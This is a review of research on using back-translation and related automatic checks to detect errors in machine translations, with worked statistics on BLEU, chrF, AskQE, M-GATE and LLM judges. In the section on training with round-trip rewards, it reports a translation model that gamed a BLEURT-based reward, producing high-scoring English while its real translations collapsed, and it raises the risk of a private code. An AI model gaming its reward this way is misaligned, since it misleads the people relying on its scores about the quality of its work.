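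The checker did much worse on real translations. It flagged 20 of the 500 unaltered passages in the Finnish rake manual. Oksanen read all 20 and found one real difference, a missing "whenever possible". In ten of the false alerts, the checker had taken "tulee", a normal Finnish way of expressing an obligation, to mean "should". In the other nine, it reported a missing negation where the Finnish translator had phrased the same instruction positively or as a restriction.

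With a 5 percent error rate and the detection and alert rates from the main test, more than half of the checker's alerts should have been real, but only one in 20 was. The manufacturer's published translations probably contain far fewer than 5 percent errors of these kinds, which would account for part of the gap. The rest comes from planted errors being unrealistically neat. In the training data, the error was often the only difference between the two texts, while human translators often rephrase without changing the meaning.

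The back-translator learned its habit of writing "must" from pairs that express an obligation differently in the two languages. Oksanen left many such pairs out of the checker's training data because they looked like errors, so the checker had little chance to learn that their meanings match. The obvious next experiment is to add them back with "Same meaning." as the answer.

### Tests with larger models

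A planted-error test can also reward a model for noticing any edit to a text, even one that doesn't change the meaning. Oksanen's harmless edits guard against this for numbers and units but not for wording. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem more thoroughly, in a neighbouring field. It checks formal specifications, which state in mathematical language what a program must do or what a theorem claims, against the plain-English requirements behind them. About a third of its 3,234 test pairs contain a rewrite that preserves the meaning, such as a double negation.

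In one round-trip method, one model (Claude Haiku 4.5) translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and another (Claude Sonnet 4.6) compares that translation with the requirement. The score averages the share of bad requirement-specification pairs flagged and the share of good pairs passed. On all four formal languages tested, this method beat a single model that saw the requirement and specification together, by 4.2 to 6.0 points. Both methods used the same list of harmless rewrites and likely errors.

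Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Detection changed less, and for specifications in the language Lean it fell from 95.9 to 88.4 percent. Amster and colleagues measured what happens when the back-translator can see the original, a risk for chatbot users. Showing the first model the requirement lowered performance by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

This looks like the opposite of Oksanen's result, where reading both texts beat translating back, but that result came after training. Before training, the small model kept 87 percent of errors visible when translating back and caught 22 percent when comparing the texts directly. Translating back also helped weak judges most in *claimcheck*. When the judge also saw the specification, the advantage was up to 27 points for the weakest judge and disappeared for the strongest. Translating back seems to help models that are poor at comparing texts in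 two languages, and to matter less as they improve. The comparison with human languages is loose, though, because a formal specification has one exact meaning.

No one seems to have run a test like Oksanen's on the largest current models with human languages, but the nearest evidence is reassuring. GPT-4's estimate of nearly nine in ten in *AskQE* is close to the small model's 87 percent before training. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* also found that strong models often keep awkward wording.

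Other evidence suggests that size alone does not make a model translate literally. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, had nine models, including GPT-5.5, translate short Mandarin sentences built around common nouns. The models used a noun's normal English translation 86 percent of the time when the sentence suited the noun, but 71 percent when the sentence made it absurd, as with a programmer who is ripe. The rate fell for every model. The experiment had no return trip, and some of the other translations may only have been unusual wordings. Still, a model that changes absurd words would hide an absurd error if it did the same on the return trip.

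Some of Oksanen's planted errors are absurd, such as an instruction for the operator to transport people on the machine. A capable model might repair these more often than the plausible mistakes that translators make.

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues put a false definition in the prompt, for example that the Mandarin word for "programmer" means "apple". The models used the false meaning in 75 percent of translations. Seven of the nine models still did so more than half the time when the prompt told them to ignore the definition, and within each family the larger model relied on it more. A company glossary given to the back-translator is therefore likely to influence the result, possibly more than the foreign text does, so leaving it out is safer when checking that text.

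### Errors that nobody planted

Real errors are harder to study, but *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives figures on them for language-model translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, into English. A model translated 3,000 of the English versions back into Pali, and a program scored how many short runs of characters each back-translation shared with the original. If reviewers read the worst-scoring fifth of the passages, they would find 67.1 percent of the errors that a panel had rated major, and 23.2 percent of the passages they read would contain one.

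These percentages imply 207 major errors, an error rate of about 7 percent. Reading 600 passages would find 139 of them and leave 68 among the other 2,400, or 2.8 percent of the unread passages. About 17 percent of the passages without a major error would also be on the reading list. These rates are nearly the same as those of Oksanen's trained back-translator, although the languages and the scoring have little in common.

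The sample deliberately included many high-risk passages, which makes errors easier to rank than in ordinary text. The round trip also added little to cheaper signals. A score based on how unusual the Pali was and how each translation compared with its peers found 147 of the 207 errors, including 128 that the back-translation also caught. Combining the two raised the total to 150.

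## Round-trip scores for ranking systems and for single sentences

To sort thousands of Pali passages by risk, a program had to score each round trip. Researchers mostly use such scores to decide which of several translation systems is best, and there is now fair evidence that this works for recent systems. The evidence that the scores identify individual bad sentences is much weaker, although people often cite the same correlations for both purposes.

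### Turning a round trip into a number

BLEU calculates the share of the returned text's word sequences that also occur in the original, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the returned text is shorter than the original. Scores run from 0 to 100.

Suppose a leaflet has the sentence "Do not drive after taking this medicine", and two round trips return different English.

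| Returned English | Single words shared | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You must not drive once you have taken this drug | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| Do drive after taking this medicine | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 67 |

The harmless paraphrase gets the lowest possible score because it has no three-word sequence in common with the original. The sentence that lost its "not" gets 67. (The fourth root of 1 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.67 is about 0.80, and the penalty for being one word short lowers it to 0.67.) BLEU is less erratic over a long text because it pools the counts from all the sentences before calculating the shares.

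chrF uses runs of up to six characters, so "taken" gets some credit for resembling "taking". It combines P, the share of the returned text's runs that occur in the original, with R, the share of the original's runs that occur in the returned text:

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The usual β of 2 gives recall more weight than precision, so an omission lowers the score more than an addition does. chrF would still score the dangerous sentence higher here, since nearly all of its characters match.

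BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in that sentence. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "drug" counts as similar to "medicine". But a dangerous sentence that drops the original's "not" can still score high, because every other word has a close match. Sentence-embedding methods such as SBERT turn each sentence into a single list of numbers and measure how close the two lists are.

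An LLM judge can treat a lost "not" as more serious than any number of rewordings. The judge in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* follows MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme for marking errors and grading their severity. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text needs a score of at least 80 to pass. If the points are subtracted from 100, one critical error fails a text, but a text with four major errors, each of which may change the meaning, still passes.

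### The dispute from 2005 to 2022

Researchers distrusted round-trip scores for most of their history. Zhuo and colleagues cite Somers (2005) and van Zaanen and Zwarts's *Unsupervised Measurement of Translation Quality Using Multi-Engine, Bi-Directional Translation* (2006) among the studies that found the scores failed to reflect forward translation quality. All of these studies tested the rule-based and statistical systems of the time. According to Burkert and colleagues, Aiken and Park (2010) partly defended the scores. When people assessed the translations, good round trips tended to go with good one-way translations.

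Interest in round-trip scores revived with neural translation and better ways of comparing texts. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) replaced BLEU with SBERT and BERTScore and reported higher correlations with human judgments than the entries in WMT's 2019 quality estimation contest achieved. Its results also changed little when a different system did the back-translation.

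Zhuo and colleagues then reproduced the old failure to find its cause. They trained versions of Moses, a statistical system typical of the 2000s, to translate between English and German, Czech or French. The versions differed in how many unlikely phrases they kept. The researchers gave each version one BLEU score for its round trips and another for its forward translations, which they compared with human translations.

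When the systems copied unknown words into their output, one score tended to rise as the other fell. Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was between −0.90 and −1.00 in all six translation directions. When the systems dropped unknown words, r was 0.99 or 1.00. Copying therefore explains much of the earlier evidence against the scores.

The near-perfect correlations make the method look better than it is, though. Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of systems the two scores put in the same order, was only 0.20 for German to English without copying. Five systems make ten pairs, so the scores agreed on the order of six pairs and disagreed on four. An r of 1.00 with four disagreements suggests that one system scored far from the rest and the others scored nearly the same.

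For neural systems, the result depends on the starting language. Zhuo and colleagues ran one multilingual system on 380 language pairs and checked whether its round-trip scores were higher where its forward translations were better.

| Score | Trip starts in the language translated from | Trip starts in the language translated into |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| chrF | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.88 |

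A round trip that tests English-to-Chinese translation can start with Chinese text, which is translated into English and then back into Chinese. The English-to-Chinese step comes last, so its output is compared directly with the original Chinese. Zhuo and colleagues give this as the reason for the higher correlations. But a doctor with an English leaflet can only start from English.

The starting language also mattered when Zhuo and colleagues ranked five systems on news texts from the 2020 WMT competition. Scores for round trips starting from the target language had an average correlation (r) of 0.86 with the forward scores, compared with 0.58 for trips starting from the source language. For English to Chinese, scores for trips starting from English had an r of 0.19 and put only six of the ten pairs of systems in the right order. On biomedical texts, even trips starting from the target language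 averaged 0.47, with a correlation of −0.04 for English to Chinese. Zhuo and colleagues suspect this is partly because they scored whole documents with a formula they had fitted to sentences.

All these forward scores are automatic comparisons with a human translation. Comparing round-trip scores with them shows whether one imperfect measure predicts another, which is useful to someone who has no human translation, but it doesn't show how often a translation would mislead a reader.

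### Six models and a correlation of 0.94

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, from April 2026, compares round-trip scores with users' opinions. Its benchmark, Lost in Translation, has 1,600 samples, made by translating 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each. One chain goes through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian before returning to English. The texts include academic abstracts, slang, and passages whose meaning depends on politeness or on what a speaker implies.

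The correlation of 0.94 comes from single round trips from English into seven widely spoken languages, not from these chains. The researchers tested only six model versions: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. They ranked the six by round-trip score and by rating on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and 0.94 is the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's ρ). Scores on a translated mathematics test had a correlation of −0.09 with the same ratings, and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test had a correlation of −0.26.

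With *n* models, and *d* standing for the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

For six models, n(n² − 1) is 210. If two neighbours swap places and the rest keep their ranks, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The two rankings therefore matched except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders agree at least this closely, which gives the paper's p-value of 0.008, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

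Six models are too few to estimate the size of the correlation precisely. A rough 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.99, and a seventh model ranked three places off could lower the correlation to 0.75. The six are also three pairs of closely related models, so they provide less information than six unrelated models would. The researchers kept to models of a similar class so that size alone would not produce a correlation, and they present the figures as showing a direction, not as standalone tests.

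Also, LMArena users vote on a chatbot's answers rather than on translation specifically, so the 0.94 is evidence that models with good round trips write answers that people like. It has little bearing on whether a particular translation was right.

The paper also tests whether models repair errors when translating back. The researchers built another 480 samples from 60 sentences that should be hard to translate there and back, including idioms, words with several meanings, and sentences whose structure becomes clear only near the end. On average, models passed 41 percent of these samples and 53 percent of the main benchmark. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both (ρ = 0.95), which the paper takes as a sign that the method is robust.

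That is weak evidence about repair, because both rankings come from round trips. A model that was good at guessing the original English would do well in both. Checking whether errors disappeared requires reading the translations in between. The researchers read some, but they give no counts. Their prompt may also have encouraged some smoothing, because it includes instructions to write naturally and avoid word-for-word translation as well as to preserve the meaning.

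The benchmark is more convincing on large differences, which even a crude score can show. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, passed 97 percent of texts on the chains of well-resourced languages and 59 percent on the African and South American chains. The next best model passed 32 percent on those chains, and more than half of the models passed under 3 percent. The score cannot show which language caused the failures, because the South American chain includes Portuguese and Spanish as well as Quechua and Guarani.

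### M-GATE: one model in both directions

M-GATE, which Burkert and colleagues published in August 2026, gives each language its own score. A model translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and then back into English. Three small LLM judges from different companies rate how much of the original meaning remains, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers tested 53 models, many both with and without reasoning.

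On the 50 hardest sentences, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.82, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Averaged over the models, German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Each language's score correlated closely with its share of web text (r = 0.86 on a logarithmic scale), as expected if the scores reflect how well models know the languages. This is good evidence that round trips can help identify the languages a model handles badly.

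To check their judges, Burkert and colleagues also had three professional linguists rate 300 round trips. The linguists' average ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the judges' average ratings, and agreement was just as good for the languages with little web text. On a single item, the two averages differed by 0.69 points, which is a lot on a scale of 1 to 5. The linguists, like the judges, saw only the English texts, so the study supports the comparison step but doesn't show whether errors in the forward translation reach the English at all.

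When one model translates in both directions, the round-trip score combines its accuracy in each. Suppose one model preserves the meaning of 95 percent of sentences in the forward direction and 85 percent in the return direction, and another does the reverse. If the errors are independent and the return translation never undoes one, both models get about 81 percent of sentences through the round trip intact. But a patient reading the forward translations would get 5 wrong sentences per 100 from the first model and 15 from the second.

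Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell in which direction a problem arose. The text that most reliably caused difficulty was a passage about two people of the same sex, in which the reader has to work out who "she" is. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" might come back as "the concerns were dismissed". Either the translation or the back-translation may have dropped the reference to her, and in a note about two patients it would matter which.

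Burkert and colleagues also accept that a sentence can pass by luck, or because an error in the back translation cancels one in the forward translation. They respond by citing Aiken and Park and the correlation of 0.94 from April. But a ranking of six models cannot answer an objection about single sentences. They kept all the intermediate translations, so someone who reads the other languages could still count the hidden errors.

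Such a count would help explain why reasoning raises round-trip scores. In M-GATE, reasoning raised scores in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average. In Lost in Translation, the thinking version did better in five of seven model pairs. Reasoning may produce better translations, but it may also give a model more opportunity to work out what the English original was.

### Why a good ranking can go with poor detection

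Zhuo and colleagues also tested round-trip scores on single sentences. They fitted a formula to more than 574,000 translations that people had rated, then used it to predict the ratings of about 148,000 others. All the round trips started in the source language, as a user's would. The table gives the correlations with the human ratings.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
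| Round-trip BLEU | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Round-trip chrF | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Round-trip BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| All round-trip scores together | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| COMET-QE, which reads the source and the translation | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| COMET-QE and all round-trip scores | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Based on the squared correlations, round-trip scores account for about 5 percent of the variation in human ratings for Chinese to English and 20 percent for English to German. Adding them to COMET-QE, a quality estimation model, helps only a little.

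A score this weak can still rank systems well, because the noise averages out over many sentences. Suppose the correlation on single sentences is 0.22 and one system is better than another by a fifth of a standard deviation in quality. The better system's average round-trip score should then be higher by 0.044 standard deviations (0.22 × 0.2). The random error in the difference between the two averages is about √(2/n), where *n* is the number of sentences each system translates.

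| Sentences per system | Chance that the better system scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

With 5,000 sentences the ranking is almost always right, but with one it is hardly better than a coin toss.

The same score is of little help to someone checking a leaflet. Suppose the worst 20 of 1,000 sentences contain a critical error, and the checker queries the 100 sentences with the lowest scores. If quality and scores both follow a bell curve, those 100 would include about 4 of the 20 errors at a correlation of 0.22, and about 8 at a correlation of 0.44. Choosing 100 sentences at random would find 2. The other 900 sentences would still contain about 16 or 12 errors, so the risk that any one of them has a critical error would fall only from 1 in 50 to 1 in 56 or 1 in 75.

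These results look much worse than the 87 percent of planted errors that stayed visible in the farm manuals. One reason is that Oksanen's program checked only for the planted change, while in an overall score one wrong word is offset by all the right ones, as happened with BLEU and the missing "not". Human ratings also cover fluency and small slips, so a low correlation with them doesn't directly measure how many critical errors were missed. Even so, comparing the doses themselves is a better way to catch wrong ones than relying on a similarity score for the sentence.

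Averaging works only if the noise affects all systems equally. Zhuo and colleagues compared two statistical systems that copied words with three systems that did not. When they scored each system through its own back-translation, the ranking correlated negatively with the true one (r = −0.30). When they had every system back-translate every output and averaged the scores, r rose to 0.98. With five systems that did not copy, the extra back-translators did not help (r = 0.52, compared with 0.58 without them). So they mainly protect a ranking against a system that has an unfair advantage.

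### Training a model on the score

Developers can also train a model to raise its round-trip score. Attia and Fikri (2026) did this with NLLB, a family of open translation models that covers about 200 languages, in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*. The model translated an English sentence into another language in four ways and translated each version back. Each version received a reward based on how much the returned English overlapped with the original, and training made the versions with higher rewards more likely. The overlap was measured mainly with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts short runs of words.

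The method needs no human translations, which makes it attractive for languages that have few. Training used 6,000 English sentences and six languages, including Wolof, Central Aymara and Russian. But the reward does not directly measure what a Wolof reader would understand. A model could earn a high reward by leaving the English words in place, or by inventing a code that only it can read, as happened with the artificial languages of Guerin and colleagues.

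Attia and Fikri tested for a private code by comparing the forward translations with human ones that the training had not used. A private code would have lowered the chrF++ scores, but they improved for all twelve combinations of language and model size. The average rose from 33.5 to 36.5 for the smaller model and from 35.5 to 38.2 for the larger.

They were also concerned that the model might produce nonsense that it could still translate back. To check, they used a separate language model for each language to estimate how probable the output was as ordinary text. The output became more probable in five of the six languages and slightly less probable in Bhojpuri. This check can catch gibberish, but a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning would pass it. They list monitoring among their precautions against copying and present sample translations.

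In one of their experiments, the model did game its reward. They replaced the reward with BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, and trained the smaller model on Central Aymara. The BLEURT scores of the returned English rose while the quality of the forward translations collapsed, because the model had found English that the metric rated highly without translating well. Rewards based on character overlap did not have this effect, perhaps because only the original wording gets a full score. NLLB had also learned from real translations beforehand, and the training penalized it for moving too far from a recent version of itself. Both probably made a private code less likely.

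Training can raise a model's average score and still leave serious errors in its translations. In one example translated from English into Friulian, the writer keeps dog treats to hand. The model translated "dog treats" as "houses" before training and as "bells for the dogs" afterward. Both translations would mislead Friulian readers, although the rest of the trained version is closer to the English.

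The training also affects how much a round trip can be trusted afterwards. The same model translates in both directions, so its reward can rise because it translates better into Wolof or because it gets better at recovering the original English. Attia and Fikri show that the forward translations improved, but their tests do not measure how many of the remaining errors show up in the returned English. In Oksanen's experiment, the back-translator hid more errors as its scores rose. Until someone runs a planted-error test on a model trained this way, users should have a different system translate its output back.

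## Other ways to compare, and checks that skip the return trip

An overall similarity score can miss a wrong dose because all the other words match. One remedy is to compare the original and the back-translation fact by fact. Another is to have software compare the original directly with the translation, so that no back-translator can hide the error by correcting it.

### Comparing answers instead of sentences

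In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat turn the comparison into a reading test. GPT-4o first splits the English sentence into simple facts, and a small classifier discards any that contradict the sentence. Llama 3 70B, an open language model, then writes questions that the sentence answers, usually three or four. It answers each question twice, once from the original English and once from Google Translate's back-translation. A program scores how closely each pair of answers matches and averages the scores. A low average suggests that the translation has changed something.

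One of their English sentences reports that 2,692 patients had an underlying health condition and 4,470 had none. They swapped the two groups in the Spanish translation. When asked how many patients had a condition, the model answered 2,692 from the original and 4,470 from the back-translation. Four of the five answers differed, although all the original numbers were still in the text.

The main measure of agreement between two answers is F1. If P is the share of words in the back-translation's answer that also occur in the original's answer, and R is the share the other way round, then

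F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Two of the paper's examples show that this has the same weakness as BLEU. In one, the Spanish translation merely used synonyms, and in the other it lost the lower end of a range.

| Original sentence | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to take off a mask | Wash your hands | Clean your hands | 0.67 |
| How to take off a mask | Throw it away | Discard it | 0.40 |
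| Size of coronavirus genomes | 26.4 to 31.7 kilobases | 31.7 kilobases | 0.67 |
| Size of coronavirus genomes | 26.4 kilobases | 31.7 kilobases | 0.50 |
| Size of coronavirus genomes | 31.7 kilobases | 31.7 kilobases | 1.00 |

The harmless translation averages 0.53 and the one with the missing figure averages 0.72, so the score ranks them in the wrong order. Someone reading the answers would immediately see which translation had the problem.

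### Scores by type of error

For a controlled test, Ki and colleagues took 971 English sentences about COVID-19 with human translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. They used GPT-4o to make one kind of change to each translation, either minor, such as a misspelling, or critical, such as a reversed meaning.

The table compares AskQE with three other scores. BT-Score, from a 2022 WMT entry by Agrawal and colleagues, is the BERTScore similarity between the original and the back-translation. xCOMET and MetricX compare the original with the foreign text directly. The figures for these three scores are averages over the five languages. MetricX counts errors, so a higher number is worse.

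| Change to the translation | AskQE (F1) | BT-Score | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| Synonym | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 3.3 |
| Harmless addition | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 2.8 |
| Misleading addition | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Omission | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| Altered meaning | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 5.7 |

AskQE's score changes sharply when the meaning is altered, such as by a reversed negation or a word replaced with its opposite. BT-Score is only 0.05 lower for an altered meaning than for a misspelling, which leaves little room for a cutoff between the two.

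AskQE barely distinguishes misleading additions from harmless ones. Its questions come from the original sentence, so they rarely concern information that appears only in the translation. If a leaflet lists fever as a symptom and the translation adds muscle pain, the question "Is fever a symptom?" gets the same answer from both texts. A broad question such as "What are the symptoms?" could expose the addition, but the model may not ask one.

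### What 75.75 percent accuracy means

Ki and colleagues also tested AskQE on biomedical texts in which professional translators had marked real translation errors. Scores fell only slightly as errors became more serious, from 0.736 for translations with neutral remarks to 0.688 for those with critical errors. The best version had a Kendall's τ of 0.265 with the human ratings, which was still the highest correlation among the methods they compared. If there were no ties, it would order about 63 percent of translation pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

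They then simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation based on one score. The user should reject any translation that the professional annotations marked with a major or critical error. Decisions based on AskQE were right 75.75 percent of the time, compared with 68.85 percent for BT-Score, 63.77 percent for xCOMET and 59.57 percent for MetricX.

AskQE seems to have reached that figure by accepting nearly every translation. One variant rejected a translation only when five answers failed to match. The model wrote an average of 3.4 questions per sentence, so this variant must rarely have rejected anything, yet it was right 74.19 percent of the time.

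The paper's breakdown of disagreements supports this. The translations on which AskQE and the annotators reached different decisions contain 2,102 of the 2,126 major errors and 138 of the 141 critical ones. The annotators' rule rejects any translation with a major or critical error, so AskQE must have accepted the ones containing these errors. On these counts, it detected about 1 percent of serious errors.

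The cutoff is partly responsible. It came from a statistical procedure that divides the scores into high and low groups without accounting for how much harm a missed error would do. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but also reject more good translations. The accuracy figure can't show whether that trade would be worthwhile, because it counts a missed critical error the same as a false alarm.

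### Does a good back-translator hide errors?

AskQE depends on errors surviving the back-translation. Ki and colleagues expected that a high-quality system would be unlikely to hide them, and at worst would add new errors that made the check too cautious.

Their own test supports this only in part. GPT-4 compared the correct translation, the altered translation and the back-translation, and judged whether the planted error was still identifiable. It was identifiable in 90 percent of altered meanings, 88 percent of misleading additions and 87 percent of omissions. The lowest figure was 83 percent, for omissions in Tagalog. Back-translation therefore hid 10 to 13 percent of these critical errors before the model answered any questions, and even the best questions could not reveal them. GPT-4 also had the correct translation for comparison, which an ordinary user lacks.

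The researchers tried removing the back-translation by having the model answer the questions from the foreign text. A program then used sentence embeddings to compare these answers with the English ones. For Spanish, the average similarity was 0.26 for misspellings and 0.23 for altered meanings. With the back-translation, the scores were 0.92 and 0.76. The very low score for misspellings suggests that the program could not compare answers in two languages properly, so the scores are a poor measure of how well the model understood the Spanish.

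### Reading the two texts together

Quality estimation doesn't require a back-translation because it uses only the source and the foreign text. Older systems learn from translations that people have rated. COMET, for example, uses a multilingual language model to turn the texts into lists of numbers, and a final layer trained on human ratings turns those into a score. COMETKiwi and COMET-QE are versions that need no human reference translation.

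xCOMET adds a severity grade for each stretch of text it marks as wrong, which is useful to a translator. It is less useful to a doctor who knows no Chinese, because the marked words are in the Chinese text.

A newer approach is to have a general language model rate the translation. In 2023, Kocmi and Federmann introduced GEMBA, a prompt that gives the model the source and the translation and asks for a quality score from 0 to 100. The method needs no training on rated translations, so it can work for any language the model can handle.

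These methods depend heavily on how well the model knows the foreign language. In *AskQE*'s controlled test, Spanish translations with a misleading addition had an average xCOMET score of 0.885, while Hindi translations with only a misspelling averaged 0.630. A hospital that used one cutoff between these scores for both languages would tend to reject good Hindi translations and accept misleading Spanish ones.

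They also have trouble with small words. Oksanen cites a 2021 test by Kanojia and colleagues in which a strong quality estimation model failed to detect when negations were removed or words were replaced with their opposites. The xCOMET and MetricX scores for altered meanings are more encouraging, but they are averages, so they don't show how many reversals a cutoff would catch.

### Critical errors as a yes-or-no question

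A doctor needs a decision about whether to use a translation more than a score for its quality. In 2021, WMT's quality estimation contest added a task in which systems had to predict which sentences contained catastrophic errors. The best result from English to German was a Matthews correlation of 0.55 (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2021, *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*).

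The Matthews correlation compares yes-or-no predictions with the correct labels. With TP for errors flagged, FN for errors missed, FP for correct translations flagged and TN for correct translations passed, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

On this measure, a perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Flagging every sentence does not raise the score, so the measure is fairer than accuracy when errors are rare.

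More recent models have not clearly improved on 0.55. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested language models on the 2021 data, WMT's 2022 data and SynCED-EnDe, a set of mostly synthetic errors that people have checked. Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Can You Go?*, ran the same tests on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The table gives the best Matthews correlation for each model.

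| Model | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, an older multilingual model | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, trained on the task | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Scores depend more on the test set than on the model. GPT-4o scores almost perfectly on the synthetic errors and poorly on the 2021 ones. Chopra and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtler changes of meaning in the 2021 data and the cleaner, less ambiguous examples in SynCED-EnDe. The WMT organizers also warn that their 2022 task used texts from a different domain and different annotations, so the jump in scores between the two years is not progress. Some of the shortfall on the 2021 data may come from sentences on which careful people would disagree.

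These experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so a current model may do better. But high scores on synthetic errors are a poor guide to performance on real ones, as the results of Oksanen's trained checker on real Finnish translations also showed.

The other scores for the trained GPT-4o-mini make 0.51 easier to interpret. They imply that it flagged about 195 of the 300 errors and 105 of the 700 correct translations in a test set, a detection rate of 65 percent and a false alarm rate of 15 percent. At those rates, it would miss 7 of the 20 critical errors in the batch of 1,000 sentences and pass about 840 sentences in total. The risk that a passed sentence is wrong would fall from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 120.

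The wording of the prompt can change these rates greatly. One prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, included an instruction to prefer "no error" when uncertain. Judging from its published scores on the 2021 data, the model caught only about one error in ten with that prompt, compared with about half with a short prompt and eight examples. The two prompts differed in other ways too, and similar advice did not hurt GPT-4o's performance. Still, a hospital would want the model to report an error when uncertain, since a false alarm leads to a phone call to an interpreter and a missed error may injure someone.

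Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, took 0.4 seconds per sentence on a laptop, so a clinic could use a small model to check a translation without sending the patient's notes to another company. The smallest models, however, missed many wrong names and numbers.

### Pali and a stronger judge

*AskQE* compares its question method with direct scores, but Metzger's *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* gives the clearest comparison between back-translation and an LLM judge. Three language models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3) translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English, and Metzger tested ways of choosing which translations a human expert should read first.

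For the round trip, GPT-5.5 translated 3,000 of these translations back into Pali, and the results were scored with chrF. For the direct check, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored the same translations with a GEMBA prompt, and Metzger averaged their scores. A second panel consisted of the translating models and Kimi K2.6, and no model scored its own translations.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen translation with a major error ranks as riskier than one without.

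| Method | AUC | Major errors found by reading the riskiest 10% | Major errors found by reading the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 0.824 | 46.4% | 67.1% |
| Judges of similar strength to the translators | 0.885 | 61.4% | 79.2% |
| Stronger judges | 0.970 | 81.6% | 94.7% |

With the stronger judges, an expert who read 300 passages would leave 38 major errors among the other 2,700, or 1.4 percent. That is half the rate left after reading 600 passages with back-translation.

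The comparison somewhat favors the judges, because GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude also decided, by majority vote, which translations had major errors. They could consult a human English translation when labelling but not when scoring, yet a shared misunderstanding of Pali could still affect both steps. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 translations by hand. On these, the stronger judges' AUC fell to 0.924 and the weaker panel's to 0.789.

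The 50 translations that the judges ranked riskiest, 10 percent of the hand-labelled set, included 43 of its 91 major errors, or 47.3 percent. That is a better result than it seems, because even a perfect ranking would have put no more than 55 percent of the errors in the top 50.

The sample favoured risky passages, so 6.9 percent of its translations had a major error, compared with an estimated 2.9 percent in the whole collection. On ordinary text, a larger share of the reading list would therefore be false alarms.

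The back-translation had its own disadvantages. It was into Pali, a language with few digital resources, whereas someone checking a translation of an English leaflet gets English back. The chrF metric also penalizes a back-translation that uses different Pali words for the same meaning. The study therefore shows that three strong judges outperformed a round trip scored with a crude comparison, but it did not test the same judges on the back-translations.

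### What each check depends on

| Check | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score on a back-translation | A faithful back-translator | Single wrong words and hidden errors |
| Questions and answers | A faithful back-translator and well-chosen questions | Added information and hidden errors |
| Trained quality estimation | Rated translations in related languages | Lost negations, and errors in languages it hardly knows |
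| LLM judge | Good knowledge of the foreign language | Errors that the judge would make itself |
| Rules for numbers and units | The number formats of each language | Any change of wording |

Knowledge of the language is the hardest of these to guarantee. Metzger tried a small public version of COMETKiwi on the Pali translations, and its ranking was close to random. Quality estimation models are trained mostly on modern language pairs, so their scores for an unusual language may look precise but mean almost nothing. A strong general model does better, but the best one available may already be the translator. The judge then has to be a model of equal strength, and such judges gave clearly worse results.

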